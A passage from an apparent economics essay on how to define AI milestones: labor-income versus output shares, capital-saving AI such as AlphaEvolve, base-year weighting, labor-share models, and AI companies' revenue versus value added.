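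Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit soon. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy, and rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations. Trammell expects the resource share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but thinks it could stay low for a long time before that. He also argues that much of the value of urban property comes from being near other people, and that this proximity will matter less in an automated economy. Urban land could therefore lose value at first, even if land as a whole later becomes scarce.

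Cheap AI doesn't automatically give landowners a larger share, because the effect also depends on how people spend their money. In Song's model, automation raises land rent only if people spend less in total on the goods that become cheaper. Suppose automation makes clothes ten times cheaper. If people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on clothes and have more left to bid for land. If they buy twenty times as many, they spend twice as much on clothes and land rent falls.

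### Why a 95 percent threshold may be impossible

Suppose a milestone requires AI to account for 95 percent of output. In the toy economy, AI that does all paid work accounts for 60 out of 100. Crediting it with every machine, building and piece of software adds 32, which leaves it 3 short of the threshold. Better AI can't close that gap because the remaining 8 is rent for land, which nobody can make. A milestone of 95 percent of labor income would instead require 57 out of 60, which is demanding but which AI could reach.

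In the real US economy, whether AI and other capital could account for 95 percent of output would depend on land's share of GDP, which the official accounts don't provide. If land receives 3 percent, AI and other capital could in principle account for 97 percent, but if land receives 7 percent, they could account for only 93 percent.

Taxes on production, which go to neither labor nor capital, lower the ceiling further. Together with a few similar items, they made up about 8 percent of US output in 2025. That would leave at most 85 to 89 percent of GDP for everything that people, AI and other machines do, so AI could not reach even a 90 percent threshold.

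## Does AI that saves capital rather than labor count?

AI that saves capital does not count toward a milestone based on labor income, even if it raises output as much as AI that replaces workers. Such AI reduces the machines, buildings, energy equipment or computing needed for a given output. For example, AI that improves scheduling might let a company run the same services on 97 servers instead of 100 without taking over any worker's task.

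### Equipment saved and people's time saved

The clearest cases come from data centers, where companies can measure small savings precisely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best become the starting point for further attempts. One result was a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines. Google had already used the rule for more than a year, and it frees an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. For a company with $100 billion of servers, that would be equivalent to $700 million of extra servers.

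Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), adds cases from databases, power grids and delivery routes. In a similar program at Meta (2026), AI agents look for code that wastes computing power and propose fixes for engineers to review. The table separates these projects' equipment savings from their time savings.

| Project | Equipment saved | People's time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Google, assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing capacity | Not reported |
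| Google, a core calculation in its Gemini models | 1% of training time | Weeks of expert work cut to days |
| Google, deciding what to keep in fast memory | Not reported | Months of work cut to two days |
| Google, database storage | 20% less data written per request | Not reported |
| Meta, fixing wasteful code | Hundreds of megawatts, for the whole program | About 10 hours per investigation cut to 30 minutes |
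| FM Logistic, delivery routes | Over 15,000 km of driving a year | Not reported |

Only the middle column shows capital savings. The time saved in the last column is ordinary labor savings, which a labor-income milestone counts through the engineers' pay. The two are connected because finding equipment savings is part of an engineer's job. Meta's engineers used to leave some wasteful code alone because they had no time to fix it. Meta says AI contributed to the hundreds of megawatts saved but doesn't say how much, so the figure is not an estimate of what AI saved.

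The improved delivery routes save both capital and labor. At an average of 50 km an hour, driving 15,000 km less a year saves 300 hours of a driver's time, as well as fuel and wear on trucks. Google DeepMind reports a 10.4 percent improvement in routing. If that refers to distance, the original routes totaled about 144,000 km a year, which one or two long-haul trucks could cover.

Evidence that AI saves capital is weaker for power grids and chips. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that decides how much each power station should generate without overloading the lines. The network's share of workable solutions rose from 14 to over 88 percent, which reduces the computing needed afterward, but Google DeepMind doesn't report that any grid needed fewer power stations or cables. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but Google DeepMind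 doesn't report how much equipment this saved.

The meaning of a percentage saving in capital also depends on its denominator. *LAVA* (2024) describes a scheduling system at Google that uses machine learning to predict how long customers' jobs will run. The system reduced stranded computing power by about 3 percent and stranded memory by about 2 percent, where stranded capacity is what remains on a machine when no other job will fit. If a tenth of all computing power were stranded, a 3 percent reduction would free only 0.3 percent of the total.

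### Adding capital to the productivity formula

The productivity formula that Korinek and colleagues use covers only tasks that people did in 2024. A second term can add the tasks that capital already did:

rise in TFP ≈ (labor share × share of labor tasks × saving) + (capital share × share of capital tasks × saving)

The task shares include only tasks that firms actually use AI to make cheaper, weighted by spending. Hulten's theorem also covers the second term, because it applies whether a person or a machine does the task.

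Suppose labor receives 60 percent of output and capital the other 40 percent, and compare two AIs:

- The first takes over a quarter of labor tasks and does them for 20 percent less. The gain is 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.03, or 3 percent.
- The second cuts the cost of 37.5 percent of capital tasks by 20 percent, by getting more out of servers, trucks and pipelines. The gain is 0.40 × 0.375 × 0.20 = 0.03, also 3 percent.

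Suppose one AI saves labor and another saves capital. Each affects tasks worth 15 percent of output and raises output by about 3 percent. On a milestone based on labor income, the first AI scores 25 percent and the second scores zero.

On an output base, the first AI would score 15 percent. The second would score the same only if making a machine's task cheaper counts as doing the task. That stretches the usual meaning of "can do", because software may decide when a pump runs, but the pump still moves the water.

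The 40 percent in this example includes land. In recent US figures, labor receives about 53 percent of output and produced capital receives roughly a third, after taxes on production and land rent are set aside. With these shares, the first AI would raise output by about 2.7 percent and the second by 2.5 percent, so the two are still close.

The savings measured so far are much smaller. If data centers and their equipment accounted for 2 percent of US GDP, a 0.7 percent saving on all of them would raise productivity by 0.014 percent, or about $5 billion a year. A 3 percent productivity gain would be worth about $1 trillion.

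### Why better machines can raise labor's share

In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) distinguish two ways technology can improve what machines do. Automation extends machines to tasks that people used to do, as when a self-checkout replaces a cashier. "Deepening of automation" makes machines more productive at tasks they already do, as when a self-checkout becomes faster.

In their model, automation always lowers labor's share of income, and it can lower wages if the cost saving is small. Deepening has the same effect as giving firms more machines, so it always raises wages. Its effect on the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor:

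% change in labor share ≈ capital share × (1 ÷ elasticity − 1) × % improvement in machines

With a capital share of 40 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent improvement in all machines raises the labor share by 0.40 × (2 − 1) × 10 = 4 percent, from 60 to about 62 percent of income. Output rises by about 4 percent and wages by about 8 percent. The labor share stays the same if the elasticity is 1 and falls to just under 59 percent if it is 2.

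A low elasticity helps workers, as in a bakery whose ovens start baking 10 percent faster. The bakers still have to make the dough, so the bakery can't sell 10 percent more bread without more of their work. Oven capacity becomes less scarce and bakers' time becomes more valuable, so a larger share of the bakery's income goes to wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo note that most estimates of the elasticity are between 0.5 and 1, although some cross-country estimates are above 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. On this evidence, capital-saving AI would probably raise labor's share.

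The two AIs that each raise output by 3 percent would therefore have very different effects on workers. If the elasticity is 0.5 and wages and the cost of capital rise at the same rate, the first would reduce the labor share from 60 to 46 percent, while the second would raise it to 61 percent. Jones and Tonetti describe earlier work by B. Jones and X. Liu in which these opposing effects balance, so income shares stay constant even as machines take over more tasks.

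But capital-saving AI can still bring a labor-based milestone closer by making it cheaper to automate work with other AI, even though its own savings don't count. Suppose an AI paralegal costs $30 an hour to run, mostly for computing, and a human one costs $28. A firm would keep the human. If capital-saving AI then cuts the AI paralegal's cost by 20 percent, to $24, the firm has a reason to switch, and labor's share could fall. The AI paralegal would also meet a price limit such as the Future Fund's $25 an hour.

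### What economic models leave out

Korinek and colleagues allow AI to keep improving at tasks it has newly automated, but leave out productivity growth in tasks that capital already did before 2024. They say this omission could be important both for growth and for sustaining the labor share. In the formulas above, it removes the second term, a source of productivity growth that would raise labor's share when the elasticity is below 1.

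In their middle scenario, labor's share falls from 60 to 56 percent by 2030. A capital-saving AI like the one in the example would add back about 1 point, a quarter of the fall. In their most extreme scenario, the share falls to 45 percent, and 1 point is less than a tenth of the fall. Their projected declines may therefore be somewhat too large, but they could be too small if better machines make it profitable to automate more human work.

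Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity also leaves out deepening, because he reasoned that generative AI affects quite different tasks from those that robots and earlier software had automated. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the underlying technology has many other uses, including detecting credit card fraud, training robots and operating self-driving cars. Fraud detection is a good example of deepening because software already did much of it, but people still do most driving, so replacing them would be ordinary automation.

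AlphaEvolve is a better counterexample to Acemoglu's argument because it is built on generative AI and makes computers more productive at work they already did. So Acemoglu's reason for leaving out deepening no longer holds, but the effect may still be small. A saving of less than 1 percent on computing would hardly change an estimate for the whole economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* predicts larger effects, for example if AI and cameras replace expensive quality-control machinery in factories, but gives no measured case.

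### Could saving capital transform the economy?

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* attributes most growth in the second industrial revolution to deepening, in which electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved processes that machines already carried out. If that is right, better machines can transform an economy without taking over many new tasks.

More recent US history suggests that both are necessary. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that most productivity growth came from better machines, whose productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. They lowered the gap to at least 3 points in a March revision (Jones and Tonetti 2026). Even a 3-point gap, compounded from 1950 to 2023, would increase the productivity of machines relative to people almost ninefold.

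In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti also consider what would have happened if machines had improved at the same rate but taken over no new tasks after 1950. Almost all of the productivity growth in private business through 2023 would have disappeared. Firms would have had excellent machines for the tasks automated by 1950, but people would still have done everything else, and their productivity would have improved slowly. Jones and Tonetti call these slowly improving tasks "weak links" because they limit what the whole economy can produce.

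These findings are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated at each date, and they warn that better data could change the results.

The toy economy shows how much weak links matter. Labor receives 60, produced capital 32 and land 8. In the table, all machines, buildings and software become more productive, while input quantities and the productivity of labor and land stay the same. Output starts at 1.

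| Productivity of produced capital | Output, elasticity of 0.5 | Labor's share | Output, elasticity of 1 | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 10 times as high | 1.40 | 84% | 2.1 | 60% |
| 100 times as high | 1.46 | 88% | 4.4 | 60% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed 1.47 times its starting level, however good the machines become. That limit is 1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.08), because production still needs labor and land. Building more machines would not raise the limit, since the economy would already have more machine capacity than it could use.

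A 47 percent gain would be enormous by the standards of economic policy, but incomes eventually rose more than tenfold after the Industrial Revolution. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain has no limit, but machines 100 times as productive would raise output only about fourfold, or somewhat more if firms also built extra machines. For capital-saving AI to transform the economy on its own, machines would have to substitute for workers more easily than most estimates suggest.

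Under Trammell and Korinek's definition, AI is transformative only if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. AI that only improved existing machines would not qualify, because it would leave the economy dependent on a limited supply of human labor.

### Capital-saving AI under Karnofsky's definitions

Suppose that capital-saving AI did somehow transform output on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Whether it would be transformative according to Karnofsky depends on which definition or route one uses:

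- **Loose definition.** It would qualify, because only the size of the transition matters.
- **Jobs and wages.** It would fail. Even if output had grown tenfold, AI might be unable to do work that earns more than a tiny fraction of wages.
- **Science.** It would qualify if AI could do everything human scientists do in developing the new technology, such as a very cheap fusion reactor. AlphaEvolve would not meet that requirement, because people choose the problems and set up the tests that score its answers.
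- **AI-centric technology.** It would probably qualify if the AI itself ran factories, vehicles and power grids, and this was the main driver of the transition.

Failing the jobs-and-wages route would not disqualify the AI, since any one of the three detailed routes is enough.

### Powerful AI with narrow abilities

A defender of labor-income milestones can reply that capital-saving AI may be powerful yet provide little evidence of general ability. A program that schedules jobs in data centers might save billions of dollars but be unable to answer an email. A new alloy that made turbines last twice as long would also save capital, and nobody would take that as evidence that machines were closer to doing human work.

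This reply is convincing for the scheduling program. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers is readable code that does one thing, and a milestone for general ability should not count the servers it saves. Counting them would also make the score depend on how much equipment a company owns, since the same rule would count for a hundred times as much at a company with a hundred times as many servers.

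The reply is less convincing for the AI that discovers such programs. AlphaEvolve has found improvements in scheduling, chip circuits, databases and delivery routes, and has made progress on open problems in mathematics. People with quite different training usually do these tasks. AlphaEvolve is limited to problems where a computer can check the answer, but it is fairly general within that limit.

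A labor-income milestone gives some credit for AI's ability to save capital but underweights it, as it does other research. Suppose AI could do all the work of 10,000 engineers who make equipment more efficient and earn $300,000 a year each. Their combined pay is $3 billion, or about 0.02 percent of US labor income. If their work cut the cost of using the country's produced capital by 1 percent, it would save about $110 billion a year, almost 40 times their pay.

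## What happens to each base as AI takes over tasks?

When AI takes over a task, the pay for that task leaves labor income. The task also gets cheaper, which changes its share of total output. Both bases change as firms adopt AI, so a milestone needs to specify the date of its weights. An AI that can do half of all paid work scores 50 percent if the weights are fixed at a date before AI spread, whatever happens afterward. If the weights are kept current, its score can fall close to zero or rise above 80 percent, depending on how buyers respond to lower prices.

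### Why a share of current wages keeps resetting

Suppose AI can do tasks that account for 30 of the 60 in labor income in the toy economy, or 50 percent of paid work. Firms then use AI for all of those tasks, and the people who used to do them find other work. Labor income now pays only for tasks that AI can't do. The share of paid work that AI can do has therefore dropped from 50 percent to zero, even though AI can still do every task it could before.

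Gradual progress has the same effect. Suppose that each year AI learns to do 10 percent of the work that still earns wages, and firms adopt it within the year. Measured against current wages, AI never gets past 10 percent, even though after seven years people do only 48 percent of the original work (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). AI could reach a milestone of half of current wages only if it gained abilities much faster than firms adopted them.

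Base-year weights avoid this problem by keeping the pay for a task in the total after people stop doing it, but the list of tasks goes out of date. Davidson, who uses 2020 weights, acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. An AI that could do everything on a 2020 list might be unable to do jobs that people took up in 2030.

### Farming and the choice of weights

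More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, and farming is a small part of output. Machines have been able to do about half of all work for generations if each kind of work is weighted by its share of the economy at that earlier time, but farm machinery adds very little to the total under current weights.

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, the users ParrotRobot and robo drew opposite lessons from farming. ParrotRobot favors current weights, under which AI can do most economically valuable work only if it still could after the economy had adjusted to it. Labor income would then be far below half of GDP, and AI's income would be above half. ParrotRobot argues that although farm machines took over what most people used to do, it makes no sense to say that they outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

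In a reply, robo defends using weights from before the change. Suppose someone in 1800 could call the year 2025 and ask what share of the economy was devoted to mechanized farming, and what share to top hats. Both answers would be tiny, and the caller might conclude that neither would matter much to humanity. A small current weight can mean that a product is trivial or that it was so successful it became cheap. With AI, robo worries about a world where remote work costs almost nothing but human manual labor is still valuable. AI could do every desk job there and still have a small weight.

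ParrotRobot objected that people in that world would not say AGI had arrived, because AI obviously couldn't do most of their work. It also objected that ordinary software could qualify under base-year weights by automating half of today's tasks over 50 years.

The objection about slow progress is a good one, but a recent base year would address it. For example, a milestone could require AI to do half of the paid work of ten years earlier. Software that took 50 years to take over half of paid work would not meet it. The other objection is more convincing about how people would use the word "AGI" than about what AI can do. Former office workers might be right that AI can't do their new jobs, but they would have changed jobs because AI could do their old ones.

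Davidson expects AI to follow the same pattern as farming. Because of "Baumol effects", spending shifts toward whatever is hardest to make cheaper, so he expects the tasks that AI automates to receive a smaller share of GDP afterward. This is a reason to fix the weights before AI automates the tasks.

### Half of labor's tasks at a tenth of the cost

In the toy economy, much depends on buyers. Suppose AI takes over half of labor's tasks, which account for 30 of the 100 in output, and cuts their cost by 90 percent. All other costs stay the same relative to one another.

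What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. When a task's relative cost falls to a tenth, buyers want 10^σ times as much of it relative to other tasks:

- With an elasticity of 0.5, they want about 3.2 times as much. At a tenth of the cost, relative spending on the task falls to 32 percent of what it was.
- With an elasticity of 2, they want 100 times as much. At a tenth of the cost, relative spending rises tenfold.

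Korinek and colleagues use the general version of this rule in their production model. If *s*ᵢ is a task's old share of spending and *c*ᵢ is its new cost as a fraction of the old one:

new share of task *i* = *s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ^(1−σ) ÷ Σ(*s*ⱼ × *c*ⱼ^(1−σ))

For the tasks that AI takes over, this gives:

- Elasticity of 0.5: 30 × √0.1 ≈ 9.5. The other tasks still count for 70, so the total is 79.5 and AI's tasks are 9.5 ÷ 79.5 ≈ 12 percent.
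- Elasticity of 2: 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300. The total is 370, and AI's tasks are 300 ÷ 370 ≈ 81 percent.

| Share of output | Before AI | After, elasticity of 0.5 | After, elasticity of 1 | After, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI takes over | 30% | 12% | 30% | 81% |
| Tasks that people still do | 30% | 38% | 30% | 8% |
| Produced capital, apart from AI | 32% | 40% | 32% | 9% |
| Land | 8% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

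Labor's share falls from 60 percent to 38, 30 or 8 percent, depending on the elasticity. The AI has the same abilities in every case, so base-year weights give it the same score, which is 50 percent of labor income or 30 percent of output. With current weights and output as the base, the AI would fall far short of a 50 percent threshold if the elasticity is 0.5 and pass it easily if the elasticity is 2.

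Under current weights, a cheaper AI can account for a smaller share of output. With an elasticity of 0.5, an AI that did every job in the toy economy at a tenth of the cost would account for only 32 percent of output, compared with 56 percent if it saved just 30 percent on each job.

The elasticity probably differs between tasks. A company that can prepare its tax return for a tenth of the price still needs only one. But if translation cost a tenth as much, the company might translate every manual, email and web page it has. A single elasticity also leaves out the effect of rising incomes. Farming's share fell partly because people don't spend all of their extra income on food.

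A smaller labor share doesn't have to mean lower pay. In this example, if wages and the cost of capital and land rise at the same rate, workers can buy 1.58 times as much as before with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.7 times as much with an elasticity of 2. This assumes displaced workers find equally well-paid tasks. It also requires about 2.5 times as much capital and land as before with the lower elasticity, and 17 times as much with the higher one. If the supply of capital grew more slowly, its owners would receive more of the gain.

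### How far the labor share could fall by 2030

Korinek and colleagues estimate how far labor's share would fall from 60 percent in each of their three scenarios, using an elasticity of 0.5.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor tasks AI can affect, 2024 weights | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Labor tasks firms use AI for, 2024 weights | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
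| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

The 4-point fall in the substantial scenario is almost as large as the fall Korinek and colleagues cite for the four decades after 1980. They also surveyed US adults about AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a labor share of 57.2 percent.

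Three changes explain the 15-point fall in the extreme scenario. Their exact formula shows the size of each:

1. AI replaces people at tasks that earned 27 percent of labor income in 2024 (0.30 × 0.90), or 16.2 percent of output. That alone would cut labor's share from 60 to 43.8 percent.
2. Those tasks become much cheaper, and their share of spending falls by about a third. Work that people still do receives more of the total, which brings labor's share back up to 49.1 percent.
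3. Firms compete for computers and other capital, so the cost of using capital rises by about 16 percent. More spending goes to machines, and labor's share falls to about 45 percent.

The last step depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. If capital were available in any quantity at its old cost, labor's share would end at 49.1 percent. If capital were much harder to add than Korinek and colleagues assume, the share would fall to 41.2 percent.

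Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Labor's share falls because nearly all of the growth in GDP goes to capital income, which is 81 percent higher. Within labor income, total pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, is 31 percent lower, and other occupations gain nearly as much pay as these lose.

This shift would affect whether an AI reaches a milestone of half of labor income. Cognitive occupations account for 62 percent of labor income at the start but only about 43 percent by 2030. An AI that could do all cognitive work and nothing else in 2030 would therefore pass the threshold if occupations were weighted by their 2024 wages, but not if they were weighted by their 2030 wages.

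### Restrepo's argument that labor's share tends to zero

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the long run under two main assumptions. The first is that AGI exists, meaning that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. The second is that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He also distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. It could grow without more supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality. The argument has four steps:

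1. Continued growth requires ever more of every kind of bottleneck work. The number of workers is limited, so computers eventually do some of each kind.
2. From then on, a worker is worth only the computing that he or she saves. If $40 of computing can do an hour of an electrician's work, an employer won't pay an electrician more than $40 an hour.
3. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but its pay has the same kind of ceiling. If wages rose above the cost of automating it, firms would automate it.
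4. Total pay therefore has a ceiling, while output grows along with computing. Labor's share of output approaches zero.

Restrepo expresses the ceiling by converting people's work into the computing needed to replicate it:

labor share ≤ computing needed to replicate all workers ÷ (that amount + the economy's computing)

His figures suggest that the ceiling is far from limiting labor's share. He puts the economy's computing at 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate, and the equivalent for one person at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. For 8 billion people, that comes to 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷. The economy's computing would have to grow to between 8,000 and 8 million times that estimate before the ceiling dropped to 50 percent. AGI could therefore exist for years while most income still went to workers. In this model, the arrival of AGI makes automation possible, but the labor share falls only as computing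 becomes abundant.

Wages could still be high if labor's share of income were close to zero. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always keep producing things the old way. The proof requires human skill and computing to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, workers have to compete with AI for it and could end up worse off.

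The simplest objection is that computers may never be able to do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* considers an economy where computers do the cognitive work and only people can do the physical work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1 and physical work receives 20 percent of spending, labor's share settles at 20 percent instead of zero. This example shows how much Restrepo's conclusion depends on his first assumption, that computers can do any kind of work, but it doesn't reveal an error in his reasoning. If physical tasks can be automated but are very expensive to automate, his conclusion still holds but takes longer to arrive.

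People may also prefer to get some services from a person. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a concert or a wedding, where customers are partly paying for particular people to be there. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only a person could provide, labor's share could not fall below 10 percent.

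Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of automation. If automation cuts workers' incomes too quickly, it can undermine its own funding. Automation can fund itself only once the savings of those who own machines and AI cover the necessary investment. They find that even close to full automation, total labor income could shrink or remain substantial, depending partly on how much AI raises people's productivity at the tasks they keep. Average pay in the remaining jobs could rise while the number of jobs fell.

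### Could a falling labor share be the milestone?

A milestone based on the labor share itself would be practical because governments already publish the figure every quarter and nobody would have to judge which tasks AI can do. It would be an impact milestone, since AI that nobody uses doesn't change income.

The obvious threshold is a labor share below half, but the United States may already have crossed it. Labor's share is just below half on the employee-pay measure that Main Street Independent reported, but above half in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for nonfarm businesses. Some countries would meet the threshold without any AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares.

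AI probably explains little of the recent decline in labor's share in the US. Based on estimates of AI use in mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a fall of only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points so far, depending on the scenario. The nonfarm business share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone. By 2030, the modest scenario would lower labor's share by 0.6 points, which would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

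The decline also began long before generative AI spread. Autor and Kausik list technology, market concentration, weaker bargaining power, globalization and demographic change as possible causes.

AI could also lower labor's share without taking over many tasks. Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon told Roytburg that 50 percent isn't a floor, because technological revolutions tend to concentrate gains in large firms at first. If AI helped a few companies dominate their markets and raise prices, more income would go to profit even if people still did nearly all the same work.

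The opposite error is also possible, because AI could take over a great deal of work while labor's share stayed the same. The most important reason is that new tasks for people can offset automation. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but were added at only about half the pace of automation over the next 30 years. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that labor's share settles near 40 percent if AI creates no new tasks and near 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. A labor share of 60 percent could therefore mean that AI had automated almost nothing, or that it had automated a lot and people had moved on to other work.

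In some models, more AI raises labor's share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital that works alongside people and ordinary machines. As with better machines in general, more AI then raises labor's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is below 1. Real AI also replaces workers, which lowers their share, so the two effects could partly offset each other.

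A falling labor share is also not a reliable sign that workers are worse off. Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in labor's share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They reason that automation can raise output by a larger percentage than it lowers labor's share. If the share falls by 5 percent and output per hour rises by 10 percent, pay per hour rises by about 4.5 percent. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and they say that if market power caused the decline, it would have reduced wages instead.

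A very fast fall in labor's share of output would be better evidence of AI's impact than any particular level. Labor's share of nonfarm business output has fallen by at least 7 percentage points since 2001. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 15 points in about four years, which would be hard to explain by mergers, trade or bookkeeping. Even that fall would be a late sign of what AI can do. By the time labor's share reached 45 percent in that scenario, AI could already affect half of all paid work by 2024 weights.

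## Can AI's own income or faster GDP growth serve as the milestone?

AI's income and GDP growth can both serve as impact milestones, but neither is a good measure of what AI can do. AI companies' income depends on how much competition they face as well as on how much work their models do. GDP growth includes the construction of data centers, which raises output before the AI in them does any work. Both measures are appealing because they don't require anyone to list tasks, weight them or choose a base year.

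### Why Anthropic's revenue is not its share of GDP

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The revenue overstates Anthropic's contribution to GDP because it includes the cost of computing bought from other companies, which counts toward GDP as their output. The operating result understates it because it subtracts employees' pay, which is part of GDP.

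Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services, buys $50 of computing and pays its staff $55. It loses $5, but its value added is $50:

value added = revenue − purchases from other firms = pay + operating profit

In this example, 100 − 50 = 55 − 5. For a real company, the right-hand side also includes depreciation, taxes on production and donations.

Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for computing under short-term contracts, which are much more expensive than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts this adjusted profit at $2.46 billion, which implies stock-based pay of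 about $1.0 billion.

These figures are not enough to calculate value added. That would also take Anthropic's cash pay and depreciation, or a full list of what it bought from other firms. But they do set limits:

- **At least $2.5 billion.** This is the adjusted profit, which adds back stock-based pay and donations. Cash pay and depreciation would come on top.
- **At most $12.0 billion.** This is revenue minus the short-term computing. Other purchases would reduce it further.

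The true figure is probably below $9 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and had revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At the same ratio of computing costs to revenue, computing would have cost about $8.2 billion in the third quarter.

The table compares these amounts with US GDP. Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and OpenAI's comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The amounts in the 2026 rows are one quarter's figures multiplied by four.

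| Measure | Yearly amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.20% |
| Anthropic's value added, lower limit | $10 billion | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's value added, upper limit | $48 billion | 0.14% |

Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast, but it is small compared with the value of the work AI can do. Chopra and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI tools could technically perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US wages. That is about $1.6 trillion a year at 2026 wages, or more than 20 times Anthropic's revenue.

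Accounting rules can also change an AI company's value added without any change in the work its models do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on computing to train models and $2.7 billion on computing to run them for customers. Computing alone cost $2.3 billion more than the company's revenue, so by the method above its value added was negative. But the US national accounts treat research and software that firms produce for their own use as investment, which counts as output. If all of the training spending counted as investment, Anthropic's value added could have been as high as $1.8 billion.

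Value added also rises when a company buys its equipment instead of renting it. Rent is subtracted from value added because it is a purchase from another firm, but depreciation on owned equipment is not subtracted. Tully found that Anthropic invested only $482 million in capital in the first half of 2026, and reports that it now plans to buy some of its own chips. Anthropic's share of GDP could therefore rise, and the cloud companies' share fall, without its AI doing any more work.

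### Why AI can do a lot of work for little income

Competition pushes the price of AI's work toward the cost of running the AI. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract, and an AI can do it just as well with $2 of computing. If only one company has such an AI, it can charge almost $200. If five companies have one, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $2. The AI does the same work in both cases, but its income is nearly 100 times higher in the first.

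The GDPval results show how small AI's income could be. GPT-5 cost 1/474 as much as a human expert. If AI did all the work in the study's 44 occupations at that fraction of their $3 trillion in annual pay, it would earn about $6 billion a year, or 0.02 percent of GDP. Actual prices would be higher because AI companies must cover training costs and harder tasks take more computing. Customers would also buy more of the work at such low prices.

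In *Satya Nadella*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive predicted that no single company would dominate AI models. He expects business customers to insist on several suppliers, and open-source models to limit what other suppliers can charge. He thinks the biggest winners will be the industries that use AI, not technology companies.

So far, competition has slowed the growth of Anthropic's income only slightly. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. If AI companies gained more market power instead, their income could rise much faster than the amount of work their models do.

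Part of what customers pay for AI goes to cloud companies and chip makers. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to Parekh. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Cloud companies in turn spend heavily on equipment. Tully puts chips and other gear at about 80 percent of a data center's cost. Memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

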